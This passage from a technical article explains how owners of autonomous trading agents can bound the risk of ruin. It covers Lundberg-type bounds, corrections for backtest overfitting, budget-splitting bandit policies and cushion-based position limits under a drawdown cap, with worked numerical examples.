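Sometimes letting the agent continue after it falls through the floor does not replace capital either. *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (Aurzada and Buck, 2019) studies insurers that may survive a period of negative capital, for example because an investor pays until they recover. For light-tailed losses and a large budget, the possibility of rescue changes the ruin probability only by a constant factor. Suppose that each time the agent falls through the floor, there is a 50% chance that the owner agrees to fund it until it climbs back to the floor. By the paper's formula, the ruin probability in the example drops only from 3.0% to 2.5%, because a rescued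 agent starts again with no budget.

### Where trading differs from insurance

Trading gains are less steady than premiums. Spielmann's version of the model adds random noise to the income. If the noise has half the variance of the losses, r in the example falls from 0.167 to 0.122, and Lundberg's bound for a budget of 20 rises from 3.6% to 8.7%.

The timing of losses matters even more. Jasiulewicz and Kordecki (2013), in *Ruin probability of a discrete-time risk process with proportional reinsurance and investment*, use a model with exactly one loss per period. Without the reinsurance and investment they also consider, the same exponential losses and average income give an r of 0.314 and a bound of only 0.2%. So an owner who assumes one loss a day will set far too small a budget if losses arrive irregularly.

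Losses also tend to arrive together, because several positions can fall on the same news. If the exponential losses in the example came in pairs, half as often, the average loss would be unchanged but the bound would rise to about 10%. Less regular bunching can raise the ruin probability far more. In an example from Klinge and Schmeck with exponential individual losses, the ruin probability no longer falls exponentially as capital grows, even though only a tenth of the total arrives in bunches whose sizes follow a Pareto law.

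Finally, the distribution of losses can change over time, because the agent changes its strategy and markets change. Martin-Löf and Sköllermo point out that insurance risks, unlike investment returns, change slowly enough for past claims to be a reasonable guide to future ones. *A Lundberg-type inequality for an inhomogeneous renewal risk model* (2015) lets the distribution vary from one loss to the next. It proves only that some exponential bound exists if, among other conditions, one exponential moment is bounded for all the losses and average profit stays positive in the long run. For independent rounds, *Lundberg-type inequalities for non-homogeneous risk models* (2020) gives a more usable condition, that the average of e^(−r × total profit so far) never exceeds 1. Under this condition, safe rounds can make up for a riskier one later.

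Both results assume independence, which fails if the agent chooses its next strategy based on its latest results. The proof above still works, because step 1 needs only that the average of e^(−rX), given everything so far, is at most 1. The agent may therefore switch strategies at any time and for any reason, provided that every strategy it uses has an adjustment coefficient of at least r. An untried strategy's coefficient is unknown, so exploring several also requires deciding how to divide the budget among them.

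### A shortcut using the mean and variance

An owner who knows only the mean m and variance s² of a round's profit can use the approximation

ruin probability ≈ exp(−2mb/s²).

This amounts to setting r = 2m/s², which is exact for normally distributed profits. With m = 0.1, s = 1 and b = 20, the approximation gives 1.8%. This is slightly too high because the account can overshoot the floor, but the true figure is at least 1.6% by Meilijson's lower bound.

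Solving the formula for the budget gives s² ln(1/p)/(2m), where p is the permitted ruin probability. In this example, a 1% limit requires a budget of 23. Halving every position halves m but quarters s², so r doubles, which lowers the ruin probability as much as doubling the budget would.

The shortcut ignores the shape of the distribution and understates the risk of ruin for the strategies that most need checking. In the earlier example with exponential losses, the mean profit is 0.2 and the variance 2 per unit of time, so the shortcut gives r = 0.2 and a ruin probability of 1.8%, when the true probability is 3.0%. *Approximations to ultimate ruin probabilities with a Wienner process perturbation* (2021) gives this shortcut value as an upper limit on r for every insurer of this type. Meilijson gives a trading-style example of a bet that wins 0.12 ten times out of eleven and loses 1 the other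 time. Its true r is 0.318, but the shortcut gives 0.351. With a budget of 20, the shortcut's ruin probability is about half of Lundberg's bound. For strategies with occasional large gains and small losses, the shortcut can overstate the risk instead.

The approximation improves as losses become smaller relative to the budget. Cohen and Young (2019) prove in *Rate of Convergence of the Probability of Ruin in the Cramér-Lundberg Model* that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the factor by which the losses become more frequent. If the exponential losses came 100 times as often at a tenth of the size, with the same overall mean profit and variance, the true ruin probability would be 1.9%, close to the shortcut's 1.8%.

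An error in m matters more than any of this. If m is estimated at 0.1 but the true mean is 0.05, the ruin probability is 13.5% instead of 1.8%. Errors of that size are common, because after 250 trading days with s = 1, the standard error of the mean is 1/√250, or about 0.063. If the true mean is normally distributed around the estimate with that standard error, the ruin probability averages about 13%. More than a third of that comes from the 6% chance that the true mean is zero or negative, which makes ruin certain.

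### The best of many backtests

So far the estimate of m has been noisy but unbiased. An agent that tests many strategies on past data and trades the best one tends to overestimate m, because the best performer is likely to have been lucky. Suppose that N independent strategies each have a true mean profit of zero, a daily standard deviation of 1 and a 250-day record. Their measured daily means then scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.063, and the agent picks the highest.

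| Strategies tested | Average measured mean of the best | Ruin probability from the shortcut, budget 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.006% |

The true ruin probability is 100% in every row. The best of ten worthless strategies already looks about as good as the strategy with m = 0.1, and the longer the agent searches, the safer its choice appears. The measured mean grows slowly with N, roughly like the square root of log N, but it appears in an exponent in the ruin formula, so even small increases can noticeably lower the calculated ruin probability.

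The usual correction works with the Sharpe ratio, here the mean profit divided by its standard deviation. The best of N strategies without skill would be expected to reach a Sharpe ratio of about

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))],

where V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and γ is about 0.577. The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado introduced in 2014, measures how confident one can be that the strategy's true Sharpe ratio exceeds this benchmark:

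DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃SR + (g₄ − 1)SR²/4)].

SR is the measured ratio, T the number of returns, g₃ their skewness and g₄ their kurtosis. Skewness and kurtosis account for lopsided returns and fat tails only as far as these appear in the record, so there is no deduction for a large loss that the strategy has not yet suffered.

The benchmark can be very demanding. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a comparison of decision models with the market, counted 545 trials and had 139 test days. It puts the resulting benchmark for one of its strategies at a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4 annualized, far above what any of its strategies achieved. In *VST* (2026), a system in which agents search for strategies together, the 20 best of 852 candidate portfolios had a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71, which the paper warns is inflated by the size of the search.

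In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) followed a single search from start to finish. An agent running on OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 model proposed 100 stock-trading strategies, and the system recorded every one it evaluated. The best had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on the data used for the search, compared with 1.15 for buying and holding the stocks. After 102 recorded trials, the benchmark used to calculate the deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.21, and the deflated ratio was 0.86, below the usual pass mark of 0.95. Over the next four years of data, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18.

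An agent can run dozens of backtests before its owner sees a result, so the correction is only as accurate as the count of trials. Gencay's system lets the agent test strategies only through tools that log each attempt, which is more reliable than asking the agent afterwards how many it ran. The correction also doesn't detect backtests that use information from the future. Gencay deliberately included a strategy that used the next day's returns, and it passed with a Sharpe ratio of about 35 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 1.00.

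A pass mark still does not supply a value of m for the ruin formula. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, compared ways of correcting the estimate itself and recommends James–Stein shrinkage, which pulls the winner's Sharpe ratio towards the average of all k strategies tested. With n days of data, the correction multiplies the winner's lead over the average by

1 − (k − 2)/(nD),

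or by zero if this is negative, where D is the sum of the squared differences between the k Sharpe ratios and their average. The less the strategies differ beyond what noise alone would produce, the more of the lead disappears.

For 100 strategies with 250 days of data, s = 1, D = 0.5, an average daily Sharpe ratio of 0.01 and a highest of 0.19, the factor is 1 − 98/125, or about 0.22. The corrected figure for the best strategy is therefore 0.01 + 0.22 × 0.18, or about 0.05. The correction raises the ruin probability with a budget of 20 from 0.05% to about 14%, and the budget needed for a 1% limit from 12 to 47. The deflated Sharpe ratio for the same strategy would be about 0.56.

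In Pav's simulations with independent strategies, the shrunken estimates ranked the winners of different searches far better than the raw ones did, with a rank correlation of 0.57 against 0.15. The advantage disappeared when the strategies' returns were very highly correlated, because luck then raises all the returns together and picking the best adds little bias. An agent that tests 100 small variations on one idea has therefore made fewer than 100 independent trials, and a correction for 100 will be too large. When setting a loss budget, it is better to correct too much and give up some profit than to correct too little and risk losing the account.

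### What the exponential bound assumes

An owner who relies on e^(−rb) is relying on all of the following:

- The strategy makes money on average after costs.
- Its losses are light-tailed, so that an adjustment coefficient exists.
- Rounds are independent with the same distribution or, more generally, the average of e^(−rX) is at most 1 in every round, given everything that has happened before.
- The value of r is right, which means that the owner has corrected the estimated profit for the number of strategies tested and allowed for the error that remains.
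- Position sizes do not grow with the account. For an agent that stakes a fixed share of its account, the same argument applies to the logarithm of account value, and it leads to the condition that Busseti and colleagues use.
- Profits stay in the account. If the owner withdraws everything above a set level while the agent keeps its positions the same size, ruin is certain in the end.
- Only the account's value at the end of each round counts. If the account can dip below the floor and recover within a round, the bound does not cover the dip.
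- The owner is limiting the chance of reaching the floor, since the bound does not limit how far below it the account may fall.

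## Dividing the loss budget among untried strategies

An agent with several untried strategies has to spend part of its loss budget finding out which ones to drop. This can greatly increase the probability of ruin, even if no single loss is large.

### The cost of not knowing which strategy is good

Suppose the agent has a loss budget of 20 and four strategies. Each round it trades one of them and either wins or loses 1. One strategy wins 55% of the time, and the other three lose on average.

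Riou and colleagues use a standard formula for arms of this kind. If an arm wins 1 with probability p and loses 1 with probability q, an agent that plays it for ever with budget B has a ruin probability of (q/p)^B when p is larger than q. Otherwise ruin is certain. For the good strategy, q/p is 9/11, so an agent that knows which strategy is good has a ruin probability of (9/11)²⁰, or 1.8%. (This equals Lundberg's bound, because an account that moves in steps of 1 cannot jump past the floor.)

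An agent that does not know which strategy is good could give each one a budget of 5 and drop any that loses it. The three bad strategies will use up their budgets if the agent keeps trying them, so the agent survives only if the good one never loses its 5. The good strategy loses its budget with probability (9/11)⁵, or 36.7%.

| What the agent knows | Total budget | Good strategy's share | Ruin probability |
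|---|---|---|---|
| Which strategy is good | 20 | 20 | 1.8% |
| The good one is among two | 20 | 10 | 13.4% |
| The good one is among four | 20 | 5 | 36.7% |
| The good one is among ten | 20 | 2 | 66.9% |
| The good one is among four | 80 | 20 | 1.8% |

With four strategies, the owner needs a budget of 80 to bring the ruin probability back to 1.8%. The owner could instead keep the budget at 20 and cut every stake to a quarter, which has the same effect but also cuts the profit per round to a quarter.

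Splitting the budget raises the ruin probability only because some of the money goes to losing strategies. If all four strategies won 55% of the time, the ruin probability would be 1.8% however the agent divided the money. Discarding candidates before funding them can therefore help if the screening is accurate enough. Cutting four candidates to two lowers the ruin probability to 13.4% if the good one remains, but makes ruin certain in the long run if it doesn't. The cut lowers the overall ruin probability only if it keeps the good strategy more than about 73% of the time, whereas choosing two at random would keep it half the time.

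An owner with a favourite strategy can also divide the budget unequally. With 14 for the favourite and 2 for each of the others, the ruin probability is 6% if the favourite is the good one and 67% if it is not. This split beats equal shares if the favourite has a better than even chance of being the good one.

### Why no policy is best for every set of arms

These figures assume that the agent sticks to fixed shares, and a cleverer policy might seem able to avoid the cost. Riou and colleagues prove a limit on how far this is possible. They start with an exponent for each arm,

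γ = the smallest value of KL(Q‖F) / E_Q[−X],

where F is the arm's true payoff distribution and Q ranges over all distributions that lose on average. KL(Q‖F), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how unlikely payoffs from F are to look like payoffs from Q. Over n rounds, the chance is roughly e^(−n·KL). Losing a budget of B at Q's average rate takes B/E_Q[−X] rounds, so the chance of losing it that way is roughly e^(−B·KL/E_Q[−X]). The smallest ratio belongs to the likeliest route to ruin. For the good strategy, this is to behave like a strategy that wins only 45% of the time. It then loses 0.1 per round, and takes about 200 rounds to lose 20.

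For an arm that makes money on average, γ is the adjustment coefficient from the previous section, here ln(11/9), or about 0.2. It is zero for any arm that loses money on average or has heavy-tailed losses.

Riou and colleagues' Theorem 10 covers arms that pay −1, 0 or 1. Choose any positive shares a₁, …, a_K that add up to 1, and compare a policy's ruin probability with

e^(−B(a₁γ₁ + … + a_Kγ_K)).

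If a policy's ruin probability is below this figure for some set of arms, it exceeds the figure for some other set. For example, an agent that always trades strategy A has a ruin probability of 1.8% if A is the good strategy, compared with 36.7% for equal shares, but it is certain to be ruined if A is one of the others.

In the example, if the three bad strategies win exactly 45% of the time and the good strategy is equally likely to be any of the four, no policy has a lower probability of ruin than equal shares. To see why, suppose first that all four strategies win 45% of the time. Ruin is then certain whatever the agent does. Let S_k be strategy k's total profit at the moment of ruin, so that the four totals add up to −20. If strategy k wins 55% of the time instead, each of its wins becomes more likely by a factor of 11/9 and each of its losses less likely by the same factor. The ruin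 probability when k is the good strategy is therefore the average value of (11/9)^(S_k) when all four win 45% of the time. Averaged over the four strategies, this probability is smallest when every S_k is −5, as it is under equal shares, which gives 36.7%.

An agent that knew more about the bad strategies could do better than one using equal shares. For example, if the bad strategies won only 20% of the time, a strategy that took several hundred rounds to lose its share of 5 would almost certainly be the good one after a run of bad luck, and the agent should keep trading it. But Theorem 10 implies that a policy relying on this knowledge does worse than equal shares on some other set of strategies.

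The theorem does not cover arms that never lose, such as cash. An agent that may hold cash can avoid ruin by switching to it when 1 unit of its budget is left, but it then stops earning. An owner who wants the agent to keep trading should treat that outcome as ruin with a budget of 19.

Regret is the profit an agent misses by not playing the best arm from the start. In the ordinary bandit problem, good algorithms keep expected total regret over T rounds to roughly log T, so regret per round shrinks towards zero. Riou and colleagues prove that no policy can guarantee this when play stops at ruin, because for every policy there is a set of arms on which some other policy earns more by an amount proportional to T.

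Any early mistake permanently lowers the agent's chance of survival. Suppose the agent plays one round of a bad strategy, which wins 45% of the time, and then plays the good one forever. Its ruin probability rises from 1.81% to 1.88%. This small increase costs the agent 0.07% of everything it could have earned later, however long it would have traded. Splitting the budget four ways costs much more, about 35 units of expected profit per 1,000 rounds.

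### EXPLOIT and its extensions

Riou and colleagues call the fixed-share approach EXPLOIT. It is a family of policies whose only rule is that the agent may not play an arm that has lost its share. An arm's profits add to its own share. The agent is ruined only if every arm loses its share, whatever the order of play, so every policy in the family has the same ruin probability, the product of the arms' separate ruin probabilities. This product equals the figure in Theorem 10, so no policy can have a lower ruin probability than EXPLOIT on some sets of arms without having a higher one on others.

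This leaves the agent free to play the arms in whichever order earns most. EXPLOIT-UCB uses a standard method called upper confidence bound (UCB). It scores each arm by its average payoff plus a bonus, which is larger for arms the agent has played less often. It then plays the highest-scoring arm that still has some of its share of the loss budget left.

However, an agent that divides its budget this way can permanently lose access to its best arm. Riou and colleagues test their policies on three arms with a total budget of 9. In each round, the best arm has a 50% chance of winning 1 and a 40% chance of losing 1, for an average profit of 0.10. A quieter arm has a 10% chance of winning 1 and a 5% chance of losing 1, for an average of 0.05. The third arm loses 0.20 on average. If each arm's share of the budget is 3, the agent has a 51% chance of permanently losing the best arm. Their formula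 then implies a long-run profit of about 0.071 per round for EXPLOIT-UCB, compared with 0.094 for a policy with the same ruin probability that always ended up on the best arm.

The quieter arm is also much safer. Its ruin probability is 0.2% when played alone with the whole budget of 9, compared with 13.4% for the arm that earns twice as much. An agent that knew this would start with the quieter arm and switch to the other once it had built up a reserve.

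EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE imitates this by widening exploration as profits accumulate. It starts as EXPLOIT-UCB. When the remaining budget reaches nB², where n is a number the owner picks, the policy treats that amount as a new starting budget and divides it equally among all the arms, including any it had dropped. It does the same at 2nB², 3nB² and so on. If p is the ruin probability of EXPLOIT, that of the extended policy is at most

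p + p^(nB) / (1 − p^(nB)).

In the example with four strategies and a budget of 20, the added risk is about two in a billion even with n = 1. Riou and colleagues prove that if n grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, no other policy earns at least as much in the long run on every set of arms and more on some.

However, the restarts come very late. With n = 1, the budget in the example must grow from 20 to 400, which takes the good strategy about 3,800 rounds, or 15 years at one trade a day. An owner could reasonably restart sooner, for example by dividing the money again when the budget reaches 100. This would give each strategy 25 and add at most 0.7 percentage points to the ruin probability.

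The table shows how often each method was ruined within 20,000 rounds, in 200 simulated runs with a budget of 9. The easier setting is the one described above. In the harder one, the arms have average profits of 0.04, 0.01 and −0.10. Thompson sampling, another standard method, plays each arm with the probability that it is the best given the results so far.

| Method | Ruined, easier setting | Ruined, harder setting |
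|---|---|---|
| UCB | 10% | 57% |
| Thompson sampling | 30% | 75% |
| EXPLOIT-UCB | 5.5% | 40% |
| EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, n = 1 | 8% | 56% |
| EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, n = 10 | 4.5% | 52% |
| EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, n = 100 | 7.5% | 54% |

EXPLOIT-UCB matches the product formula, which gives 6.4% and 40%. Thompson sampling, one of the best methods for the ordinary bandit problem, is by far the most dangerous. In the easier setting, the extended policy with n = 10 also had the lowest regret.

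The results in the harder setting are puzzling. The bound for the extended policy is also about 40%, and 52% to 56% is too far above that to be chance. With n = 100, the budget would also have to reach 8,100 before the first restart, but an arm that earns 0.04 per round gains only about 800 in 20,000 rounds. The extended policy should therefore never restart and should behave exactly like EXPLOIT-UCB. The simulated version probably differed from the published description, so an owner should test the restarts before relying on them.

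When Riou and colleagues raised the budget to 30 in a setting much like the easier one, ruin almost disappeared and Thompson sampling earned the most. Fixed shares are useful when the budget is tight but reduce profit when it is ample.

Real trading results are not whole numbers, so an arm can overshoot its share. For payoffs anywhere between −1 and 1, the generalised EXPLOIT policy drops an arm up to 1 unit early to protect the others' shares. Riou and colleagues show that the gap between its guarantee and their lower bound is equivalent to at most K + 1 units of budget for K arms. With four arms and a budget of 20, that is up to a quarter of the budget. If the good strategy had fractional payoffs but the same exponent, the guaranteed ruin probability would rise from 36.7% to 45%. The product formula also assumes independent rounds, but in a long market downturn several strategies could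 lose their shares one after another.

### Spending only what a safe baseline has earned

Some agents can explore without using their starting capital. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) consider a company that wants to try new designs for its website but can't let its revenue fall more than 10% below the usual level at any time. The usual design is a default arm with a known average payoff μ₀. After t rounds, the agent must have earned at least (1 − α)μ₀t, where α is 0.1. Each round on the default arm therefore adds αμ₀ to a budget for exploration.

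Conservative UCB first finds the arm that ordinary UCB would play. It then pessimistically estimates the exploration budget that would remain after playing that arm, using the lower end of each arm's confidence interval. It plays the arm if the estimate is zero or more, and the default otherwise. This rule keeps the constraint satisfied across all rounds with a probability the owner chooses.

A simpler method is to play the default arm until the budget is large enough to cover any later losses from ordinary UCB. This multiplies the regret by a factor of order 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 if α is 0.1 and μ₀ is 0.5. Conservative UCB instead adds a fixed amount of regret of order K/(αμ₀) for K new arms, ignoring logarithmic terms. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid added regret of this order for every set of arms. In their simulations, Conservative UCB's average regret per round eventually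 came close to that of unconstrained UCB.

A trading agent's natural default is to hold cash and earn interest. Suppose the account of 100 earns 4% a year, and the owner lets the agent spend half the interest on exploration. The agent can lose 2 a year, so it must wait six months before a trial that could lose 1. Exploration is very slow under this rule, but the original 100 is never at risk if the agent saves up the full possible loss before each trial.

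Conservative UCB does not require this. Its constraint applies to the expected payoffs of the arms the agent has played, not the payoffs it actually received. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the actual total after 100 rounds typically differs from its expected value by about 10, while the allowance in the example with α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5 is only 5. The account can therefore be well below the permitted minimum while the constraint still holds. The guarantee also assumes that no arm loses money on average and that payoff noise has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's.

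Later papers differ on whether they constrain the actual or the expected payoff. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) requires the actual total to stay above the required minimum on every path, which is much closer to what an owner means by a loss limit. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the constraint to each round separately, so good rounds cannot offset bad ones, but it again constrains the expected payoff.

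Riou and colleagues point out that conservative bandits need an arm that adds to the budget without risk. An index fund would not work, because its losses could use up the budget before the agent tried anything else.

### A tunable aversion to ruin

Veroutis and Godin (2024), in *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods*, drop the fixed shares and charge the agent for ruin instead. Their agent maximises

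expected change in the budget − λ × probability of ruin by round T,

where the owner sets λ. To estimate this for an arm, the agent draws at random, with replacement, from the payoffs it has already seen from that arm, and simulates 100 possible futures in which it plays nothing else. This technique is called bootstrapping. The agent adds a UCB bonus and plays the arm with the highest total. The method does not require payoffs to be bounded or to take only a few values.

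Veroutis and Godin tested it on eight arms with normally distributed payoffs, whose averages lay between −0.01 and 0.01. The starting budget was 0.5, and each of the 1,000 runs lasted up to 500 rounds.

| Method | Survived | Average final budget |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 19.5% | 0.81 |
| Bootstrap, λ = 0 | 34.6% | 1.49 |
| Bootstrap, λ = 1 | 42.7% | 1.62 |
| Bootstrap, λ = 10 | 69.7% | 1.72 |
| Bootstrap, λ = 100 | 73.6% | 1.84 |
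| Bootstrap, λ = 1,000 | 74.6% | 1.74 |

Making the agent more cautious by raising λ from 0 to 100 more than doubled its survival rate and also increased its final budget. Raising λ further slightly improved its chance of survival but reduced its profit.

But λ is a penalty rather than a hard limit. A penalty 2,000 times the starting budget still left a quarter of the agents ruined, and the owner cannot tell in advance what ruin probability a given λ will produce. Bootstrapping also gives no weight to losses larger than any the agent has seen.

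The objective has a further weakness when one loss can exceed the remaining budget, because it counts the loss only up to that budget. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, show what this can do. In their example, an agent has a budget of 10 and one round left, and must choose between three actions:

| Action | Possible results | True average | Average with losses counted up to 10 |
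|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The agent picks the extreme action, even though the moderate one has a higher true average and a much smaller worst loss. When more rounds remain, the prospect of future profit pushes the agent towards safer choices, so it can be sometimes too bold and sometimes too timid.

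Penalizing ruin does not fix this, because the extreme action is less likely to cause ruin than the moderate one. Under Veroutis and Godin's objective, the agent would prefer the extreme action to the moderate one at every λ, and would switch to the safe action only when λ exceeded 160. The problem hardly arises in Riou and colleagues' model, where no loss is larger than 1. It is another reason to score the full loss in markets where prices can jump.

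### Heavy-tailed regret from light-tailed payoffs

An agent can also do very badly by giving up on a good strategy too soon. Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, study algorithms whose average regret grows as slowly as theory allows. They prove that for many common light-tailed payoff distributions, including the normal, the regret R of such an algorithm satisfies

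P(R > x) ≈ 1/x

for all large x up to a fixed fraction of the number of rounds T. The approximation is rough, since it matches only the power of x. Regret therefore has a tail index of about 1, up to a ceiling set by T, even though no single payoff is heavy-tailed.

Large regret usually starts with bad luck on the best arm. The algorithm's estimate of that arm's payoff ends up too low, so it rarely plays the arm again and seldom corrects the estimate. A rough calculation shows where the 1/x comes from. It uses two arms with normally distributed payoffs of variance 1, whose means differ by Δ. A common form of UCB gives an arm a bonus of √(2 ln t / n) if the agent has played it n times by round t.

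1. Suppose that, after n plays, the better arm's measured average is d below the other arm's true average. The chance of such a poor start is roughly e^(−n(d + Δ)²/2).
2. The agent then plays the other arm, whose bonus soon becomes negligible. It returns to the better arm only when that arm's bonus has grown to d, which happens at about round x = e^(nd²/2).
3. The chance of staying away until round x is therefore roughly x^(−(1 + Δ/d)²). When the start is very poor, d is much larger than Δ, and this is close to 1/x.

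This risk is hard to see in the average, because a 1/x tail that stops at T has an average of only about ln T, the rate these algorithms are designed to achieve.

Small errors in the model can make regret grow much faster. If the better arm's payoffs have variance 2 and the algorithm assumes 1, the exponent in the last step halves, and average regret grows roughly like √T instead of ln T. Fan and Glynn prove that as the true variance rises further, regret can grow at a rate arbitrarily close to linear in T. Wrongly assuming that payoffs are independent over time has a similar effect. Both errors are likely in markets, where volatility changes and calm and turbulent periods tend to persist.

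Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, extend the analysis to broader classes of payoffs. For bounded payoffs, and for heavy-tailed ones with a known limit on a suitable moment, they prove that an optimal form of UCB has a regret tail no heavier than about 1/x. The exact tail is still unknown for these classes. For payoffs that can take only a known, finite set of values, they find the tail's exact power. With two arms that each pay 1 or −1, one winning 55% of the time and the other 45%, their formula gives a tail index of about 1.34. This tail is still heavy, but it is lighter than 1/x because the worst possible start is a loss on every pull.

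Fan and Glynn show that exploring 1 + b times as much changes the tail from 1/x to about 1/x^(1+b), or lighter. Doubling exploration therefore raises the tail index from 1 to at least 2, but it also roughly doubles average regret. The extra exploration also gives the agent some protection if its assumptions about variance or correlation are wrong.

Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022) designed a policy with a worst-case average regret of about √T. The probability that its regret is proportional to T falls roughly like e^(−c√T) for some positive constant c. The policy explores more than standard UCB at the start and less towards the end.

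In the survival bandit, an agent with a small budget should stay with whatever is working, which seems to conflict with exploring heavily at the start. Fixed shares partly resolve this conflict. For whole-number payoffs, every EXPLOIT policy has the same ruin probability, so the agent can explore as widely as it likes within the shares without making ruin more likely. The shares also keep the agent from persisting with a losing strategy for long, but it can still settle on a mediocre one that makes a little money. Once the best strategy has lost its share, the agent cannot return to it until profits are large enough for a restart.

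## Turning a drawdown limit into a maximum position

An agent with 15 left to lose can safely hold up to 15 of an asset that might become worthless, or up to 60 of one that never falls more than 25% before the agent can sell. Under a drawdown limit, the maximum position keeps changing, because every new peak raises the floor and every loss brings the account closer to it.

### Positions in proportion to the cushion

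The cushion C is the account value V minus the floor. With a 20% drawdown limit and a highest value so far of P,

C = V − 0.8P.

In *Optimal Investment Strategies for Controlling Drawdowns*, Grossman and Zhou (1993) derived the best policy for an investor with a drawdown limit. If the investor would put the same share of wealth at risk at any level of wealth without the limit, they should hold risky assets in proportion to the cushion, which is their wealth minus the lowest level the limit allows. With a multiple of 4, an agent with a cushion of 15 holds 60 in risky assets.

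Investors already used a similar rule with a fixed floor. A rising floor works differently when the account is at its peak, because any gain also raises the floor. Suppose the account is at a peak of 100 with a floor of 80, which leaves a cushion of 20, and is equally likely to gain or lose 5. After a gain, the floor rises to 84 and the cushion is 21. After a loss, the cushion is 15. The average is 18, so the agent should expect to hold less after the next round, even though the bet is fair. Well below the peak, a gain adds as much to the cushion as a loss of the same size removes, so a profitable strategy can be expected to increase it.

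Grossman and Zhou's investor trades continuously, so the investor cuts the position as the price falls. Suppose the agent holds 60 with a cushion of 15, and the price falls by 25%. If it falls in many small steps and the agent cuts the position back to 4 times the cushion after each one, about 4.7 of the cushion is left. If the whole fall happens overnight, the cushion is gone, and an overnight fall of 30% takes the account to 77, below the floor.

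Klass and Nowicki (2005), in *The Grossman and Zhou investment strategy is not always optimal*, showed that the strategy no longer guarantees the best long-run growth when the investor can trade only at intervals. A likely reason is that a large gain can carry the account past its old peak. The part of the gain below the old peak adds to the cushion, while the part above it mostly raises the floor. The best multiple then depends on how far the account is below its peak. The loss from ignoring this may be small, because when Hsieh computed the policy with the highest expected wealth for horizons of 21 and 63 trading days, the multiple was almost constant.

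### The largest position that keeps the limit on every path

A theorem that Hsieh published in September 2026 gives the exact condition for trading in rounds. Suppose the agent knows a bounded set that contains every possible return in the coming round. A position is certain to keep the account within its drawdown limit in that round if and only if

worst possible loss + trading costs ≤ cushion.

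The proof is short. Take an account that is within a 20% limit, and let V′ be its value after the round.

1. If V′ is above the old peak P, the account is at a new peak. Its drawdown is zero, so the limit holds.
2. Otherwise the peak and the floor have not moved. The limit holds exactly when V′ ≥ 0.8P, which means that the loss, including costs, is no larger than the cushion.
3. If the worst possible loss passes this test, so does every other outcome, and the agent can apply the same test in the next round. If it fails, at least one possible return breaks the limit.

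Nothing in the argument requires independent rounds or a particular distribution of returns. For an account with a peak of 100 and a floor of 80, the largest positions before costs are:

| Account value | Cushion | Worst return −10% | Worst return −25% | Worst return −100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 200 | 80 | 20 |
| 95 | 15 | 150 | 60 | 15 |
| 85 | 5 | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| 81 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 1 |

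Trading costs reduce these figures slightly. If they are 0.5% of the position, the 60 in the table becomes 15/0.255, or 58.8. For a short position, which gains when the price falls, the worst case is the largest possible price rise. If the price can rise without limit, the agent may not hold a short position of any size.

All open positions share one cushion. Suppose the account is at 95 and the agent wants equal amounts of strategies A and B, each of which can lose 25% in a round. If both could lose that much in the same round, the agent may hold 30 of each. If it knew that neither strategy ever loses more than 5% when the other loses 25%, and that this is the worst combination, it could hold 50 of each. But an agent rarely knows how untried strategies behave together in their worst rounds, so it should normally add up their separate worst losses.

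The obvious alternative is to invest a constant share of the account. To guarantee a drawdown limit d over N rounds, Hsieh shows, the worst loss in a single round must be no more than

1 − (1 − d)^(1/N)

of the account. For a 20% limit over 252 trading days, this is 0.09%. With a worst return of −25%, the agent could invest only 0.35% of its account, compared with 80% at the start under the cushion rule. A constant share has to be small enough to survive 252 worst days in a row, whereas the cushion rule cuts the position after each loss.

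Hsieh proves that the best cushion-based policy never has a lower expected return than a constant share under the same limit. Its expected return is strictly higher if the constant-share policy makes money on average and there are at least two rounds. In simulations with an S&P 500 fund and a long-term US government bond fund, the cushion-based policy had the higher expected return at every limit tested from 5% to 60%. The simulations drew each day's returns from the 2,910 trading days between January 2015 and July 2026, so they could not include a day worse than the worst in that period.

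That assumption can fail badly. In *On Data-Driven Drawdown Control with Restart Mechanism in Trading*, Hsieh (2023) used 2019 prices to set bounds on Bitcoin's daily returns, then tested the policy on prices from January 2020 to September 2022. The 2019 bounds allowed a position of up to 7.08 times the cushion, which implies a worst daily return of about −14%. On 12 March 2020, Bitcoin fell by about 37%, which would have pushed an agent at the permitted maximum past its limit. Hsieh had halved the computed optimum to allow for estimation error, so his agent held 2.57 times its cushion and could absorb a fall of up to 39%.

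For shares bought without borrowing, −100% is the only worst-case return you can assume without data. Under that assumption, the position can be no larger than the cushion, which is a sensible starting point for a strategy with no track record.

### Kelly bets

An agent that always takes the largest permitted position loses its entire cushion the first time the worst return occurs. The usual starting point for choosing a smaller position is the Kelly criterion, which John Kelly proposed in 1956. It selects the bet that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. When an agent bets a fixed share of its account, each round multiplies the account by some factor. The logarithms of these factors add, so their average determines how fast the account grows in the long run.

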